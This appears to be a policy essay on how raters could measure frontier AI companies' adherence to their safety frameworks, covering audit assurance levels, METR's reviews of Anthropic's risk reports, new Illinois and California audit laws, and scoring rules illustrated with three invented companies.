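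AAL-2 is the lowest level that would give a rater much evidence of adherence. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts what the company says, so the audit is closer to a system card with some independent tests added. At AAL-2, the auditor could repeat some of the company's tests and check whether it followed its release procedure for a particular model. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-1 was already achievable and that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. They estimated that AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

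An AAL-1 audit is estimated to cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, though these figures are very uncertain. Auditing all twelve companies in SaferAI's ratings would therefore cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million at AAL-1 and at least $12 million at AAL-2. Raters are unlikely to pay that themselves, so they will probably have to use audits that companies have commissioned.

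To turn an audit into an adherence mark, a rater would need to know which version of the framework the auditor used, how many commitments it tested, how many of those the company had kept, and the audit's assurance level and date. The date matters because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes its systems. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to get a chance to fix problems before an auditor publishes its results. That is good for safety, but a report listing only unresolved problems would make a company's past adherence look better than it was.

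### Compliance reviews and METR's reviews of Anthropic

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes compliance reviews, in which an outside party assesses whether a company follows its framework. It distinguishes these from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risks. The paper discusses who could conduct a compliance review, what information they could use, what they could disclose and how a finding of non-compliance could affect development. Disclosure matters most to a rater. If a company publishes only that a review took place, the rater can confirm that it kept its promise to hold one, but nothing more. If it publishes a result for each commitment, the rater has most of what is needed to score adherence.

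Anthropic and G42 had promised compliance reviews by the time that paper appeared in May 2025. METR's published reviews of Anthropic instead examine the soundness of the arguments in the company's risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models. This tests Anthropic's judgement more than its compliance with procedures. The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 3.4, has a section on external review of these reports, covering how Anthropic selects reviewers, when they get access and what a review contains.

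METR's reviews have found weaknesses in Anthropic's reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), based on an unredacted copy, concluded that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but that more analysis would help in places. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on AI automating research and development. METR did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk from this was very low.

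The November review bears more directly on adherence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic reported in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that it had updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report, so a rater would have to check which definition applied. Whether a model has crossed such a threshold is still the kind of judgement that Karnofsky said the old policy put pressure on.

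A finding of "plausible" doesn't establish a breach. A rater could record any commitment that depends on this threshold as disputed, rather than kept or broken, and quote METR's reasons. The rater could also use the May review to lower Anthropic's score for the quality of its risk assessment, but that score wouldn't measure adherence.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announces that the company has since begun giving a METR team access comparable to an employee's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that this is the top of three tiers and that METR is the only evaluator in it. Its six team members have company computers, office space and internal tools. Evaluators in the middle tier have less access but, like METR, can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need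 Anthropic's approval first. A rater should therefore give more weight to favourable findings from the upper two tiers, because readers can't know which findings from the lowest tier Anthropic declined to approve.

METR's new access looks closest to AAL-2, with some features of AAL-3. METR would be well placed to review compliance with each commitment if it chose to.

### Audits required by law

Illinois will be the first American state to require audits that bear on adherence. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent in its frontier AI law, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost such a company at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. The bill passed 52 to 5 in the Senate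 and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with these requirements. The auditor must get access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Its report must cover:

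- whether the company has "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements;
- the company's internal controls, including how much authority it gives the senior staff responsible;
- the audit's methods, the information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a summary. Most companies will probably be found to have substantially complied, so the verdict alone won't help a rater rank them. The list of deviations will be more useful because a rater could match each one to a clause and count it. The law also prohibits materially false statements about compliance with a framework, except reasonable ones made in good faith. According to Latham & Watkins, another law firm, only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to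 $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

California's two new laws regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to engage one, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and the sponsor's office calls the scheme voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The organisations will report annually on their standards and methods, but SB 813 does not require them to publish findings about particular companies.

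California's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), unregistered auditors will then be barred from doing the audits it covers, and anyone will be able to report a registered auditor for misconduct. A rater could use the register to decide whose audits to trust, but it would still have to get the audits from the companies, because auditors give their reports to the companies they audit.

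Federal law could override the Illinois requirement before anyone publishes a report under it. Gallagher writes that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pre-empt state AI laws, but did not propose federal requirements for independent verification. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would also have displaced much state law. The Illinois Act lets companies comply with a federal standard instead only if that standard includes comparable independent audits, but Congress wouldn't be bound by that condition.

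### Three invented companies

Suppose a rater scores each company out of 100 on the text of its framework and on its adherence to that framework. Company A has a demanding framework and breaks most of its promises (text 80, adherence 40). Company B promises half as much and keeps nearly all its promises (40 and 90). Company C's framework has so few real requirements that following it is easy (10 and 100).

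| Scoring rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 80%, adherence 20% | 72 | 50 | 28 | A, B, C |
| Equal weights | 60 | 65 | 55 | B, A, C |
| Adherence alone | 40 | 90 | 100 | C, B, A |
| Text × adherence ÷ 100 | 32 | 36 | 10 | B, A, C |

Weighting text at 80% puts A well ahead even though A breaks more promises than it keeps, the outcome critics of document-based ratings object to. Scoring adherence alone is no better, because it puts C first for having promised almost nothing, and any other company could reach 100 by deleting the promises it doesn't keep.

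Weighting text and adherence equally gives the same order as multiplying them, but the order depends heavily on the weights. If text counted for 40%, C would score 64 and overtake A, which would score 56. If text counted for less than 25%, C would come first. Multiplying the scores means C can never score more than 10, however faithfully it follows its framework.

Suppose an ideal framework has 100 equally important commitments, the text mark is the number of them a company has made, and the adherence mark is the percentage of those it keeps. The product of the two marks is then the number of ideal commitments the company has made and kept, which is 32 for A, 36 for B and 10 for C.

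This also shows how redrafting affects the rating under each rule. Suppose A edits its framework without changing its conduct, either by adding ten promises it won't keep or by deleting the 48 it already breaks.

| Scoring rule | A now | A adds ten empty promises | A deletes its broken promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 80%, adherence 20% | 72 | 79 | 46 |
| Equal weights | 60 | 63 | 66 |
| Adherence alone | 40 | 36 | 100 |
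| Text × adherence ÷ 100 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

Equal weights raise A's score in both cases, and only the product leaves it unchanged in both. Under the product, A can't gain by polishing its framework or by gutting it. To raise its score, it has to keep more of its promises, or make new ones and keep them.

A rater might still want to penalise the deletion, because outsiders can no longer hold A to those promises later. A log of changes like Watchtower's would show the deletion. Raters could also leave promises that have never come due out of the adherence mark. A company that pledged to pause at a threshold it hasn't reached has neither kept nor broken the pledge, and counting it as kept would give the company full adherence marks for a promise it hasn't yet had to act on. The text mark would still fall if the company dropped such a promise.

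Alaga and colleagues suggest multiplication themselves, in a footnote. Their possible formula multiplies the three categories after giving each a weight:

(w₁ × effectiveness) × (w₂ × adherence) × (w₃ × assurance).

These weights would not affect any ranking, because they combine into a single number, w₁w₂w₃, that multiplies every company's score equally. A rater that wanted adherence to matter more would have to raise it to a power instead. Squaring adherence (as a fraction) gives scores of about 13 for A, about 32 for B and 10 for C, so B's lead over A becomes much larger.

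The product also has weaknesses. Real text marks aren't counts of equally important promises, so a framework that scores 80 doesn't necessarily offer twice the protection of one that scores 40. A would tie with B if its adherence were 45 instead of 40, and no auditor could measure adherence that precisely. The product is therefore much more reliable for placing C than for ranking A against B. It also gives no credit for good practices that a company never promised.

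### Hollow standards

Gallagher objects that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its thin SB 53 document. This objection is weaker if a rater multiplies a text score by an adherence score, because a thin document limits the result however well the company follows it. But both scores must come from the same document. If the rater multiplied the text score of Anthropic's detailed policy by the adherence score from an audit of the thinner one, Anthropic would get credit for strict promises that nobody had checked. This mistake would be easy to make, because Illinois auditors may well examine whatever document a company designates as its legal framework.

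A low score doesn't force a company to promise more, so Gallagher wants independent minimum standards. She points to financial auditing in the United States, where companies don't write the rules that their own auditors apply. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a non-profit, writes them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees the board. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which the government would define the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to develop ways to achieve them.

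Gallagher reports that Dean Ball regards SB 53's lack of prescription as arguably a strength, because he thinks the technology is moving too fast for legislators and wants technologists to lead. A legal minimum written around today's tests could oblige companies to keep running them after they had stopped being informative, as nearly happened with one of OpenAI's biology tests for o3. Companies could also meet a fixed minimum and do nothing beyond it.

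Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but she thinks recent disputes show what happens when the companies write them. So she and Ball disagree less about whether legislators should specify tests than about whether anyone other than the companies should set a minimum. Ball also co-wrote the auditing paper, so his objection to prescribing the content of frameworks doesn't necessarily extend to outside checks on whether companies follow them.

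California considered a version of what Gallagher wants. According to a July 2026 committee analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for legal compliance and more advanced safety standards. The enacted law has no commission and instead directs the agency to consider existing standards and consult working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

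Ball's argument is strong against writing specific tests into a statute, but weaker against a body that can revise its standards every few months, or against basic requirements that don't depend on the technology, such as naming who can stop a release. The Illinois Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover but lets companies decide how strict to be on each, so a company could address all ten and still resemble C. For now, raters' criteria are the nearest thing to independent minimum standards, although they have no legal force. If Ball is right that nobody yet knows the best standards, the text mark partly measures agreement with the rater, and so does the product.

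### Companies that admit their lapses

Counting adherence could penalize companies for disclosing their own lapses. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its risk report that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the lapse lasted eleven months and that Anthropic also downgraded a judgement it had made in February. A rating that subtracted points for each known lapse would lower Anthropic's score for admitting this one.

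A rater can avoid this by entering unknown adherence as a range and ranking companies by the low end. Take the earlier invented company that had kept 9 of its 12 visible commitments and had 28 hidden ones, so that its adherence was somewhere between 22.5% and 92.5%. If its text scored 80, the product would be between

80 × 0.225 = 18 and 80 × 0.925 = 74.

If the company then admits to breaking one of the hidden commitments, the low end stays at 18, because the rater had already counted that commitment as possibly broken. Only the high end falls, to 72. If the company instead lets an auditor check 20 of the hidden commitments and the auditor finds that it kept all of them, the low end rises to

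80 × (9 + 20) ÷ 40 = 58.

Company B, with a product of 36, would rank above this company before the audit and below it afterwards. A company that behaves well therefore has a reason to allow an audit, and one that admits a lapse does no worse than one that hides it.

Ranking by the low end of the range treats silence as failure, much as the study of the White House commitments did, and it would be unfair to a company that had good reasons to keep quiet about its security. Publishing both ends of the range shows the uncertainty, and a confidential audit lets such a company raise its score without publishing the details. Ranking this way also doesn't reward candour, since admitted and hidden breaches count the same. A rater could give some credit for lapses that a company found, reported and fixed itself, but would then have to judge whether the fix worked.

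Alaga and colleagues' assurance category serves a similar purpose, because multiplying by it lowers the score of a company that outsiders can't check. A rater that used both the low end and the assurance mark would penalise secrecy twice.

### Who pays the auditor, and what stays secret

An auditor that depends on the companies it audits may be reluctant to criticise them. Illinois prohibits financial interests between the two and payment that depends on the result, but it lets the company choose and pay the auditor. California's laws set rules on conflicts of interest but also let the audited company pay. These rules don't prevent a company from choosing a lenient auditor, or an auditor from hoping for next year's contract.

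Brundage and colleagues go further and want standard terms that stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and, from AAL-3 upwards, payment by someone other than the audited company. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. Until something like this exists, a rater could widen the range around an adherence mark when the audited company paid for the audit.

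METR published two findings that were unwelcome to Anthropic, and Anthropic has since given it more access, which offers some reassurance about the independence of its reviews. But CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports concern among researchers and evaluators that the leading laboratories could influence independent reviews too much by controlling access and publication. Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement. Raters can also use only the reviews that companies agree to, and the companies with the most to hide may not agree.

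Secrecy limits how much of an audit reaches the rater, even when the audit is honest. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in predefined categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. In its November review, METR committed to describing every redaction that was important to its conclusions. If the auditor says that a finding doesn't depend on the missing material, the rater can use the finding as it stands.

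Illinois offers less protection. A company can redact its audit report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe what it removed and why as far as those concerns allow. The audit provisions don't require the auditor to say whether it agrees with the redactions. The company may also redact the copy it gives the attorney general on request. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to a company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, with a summary for everyone else. A rater with only the summary could still calculate an adherence mark if the auditor stated how many commitments it had tested and how many of those the company had kept. Publishing those two numbers would reveal very little about how a company protects its model weights.
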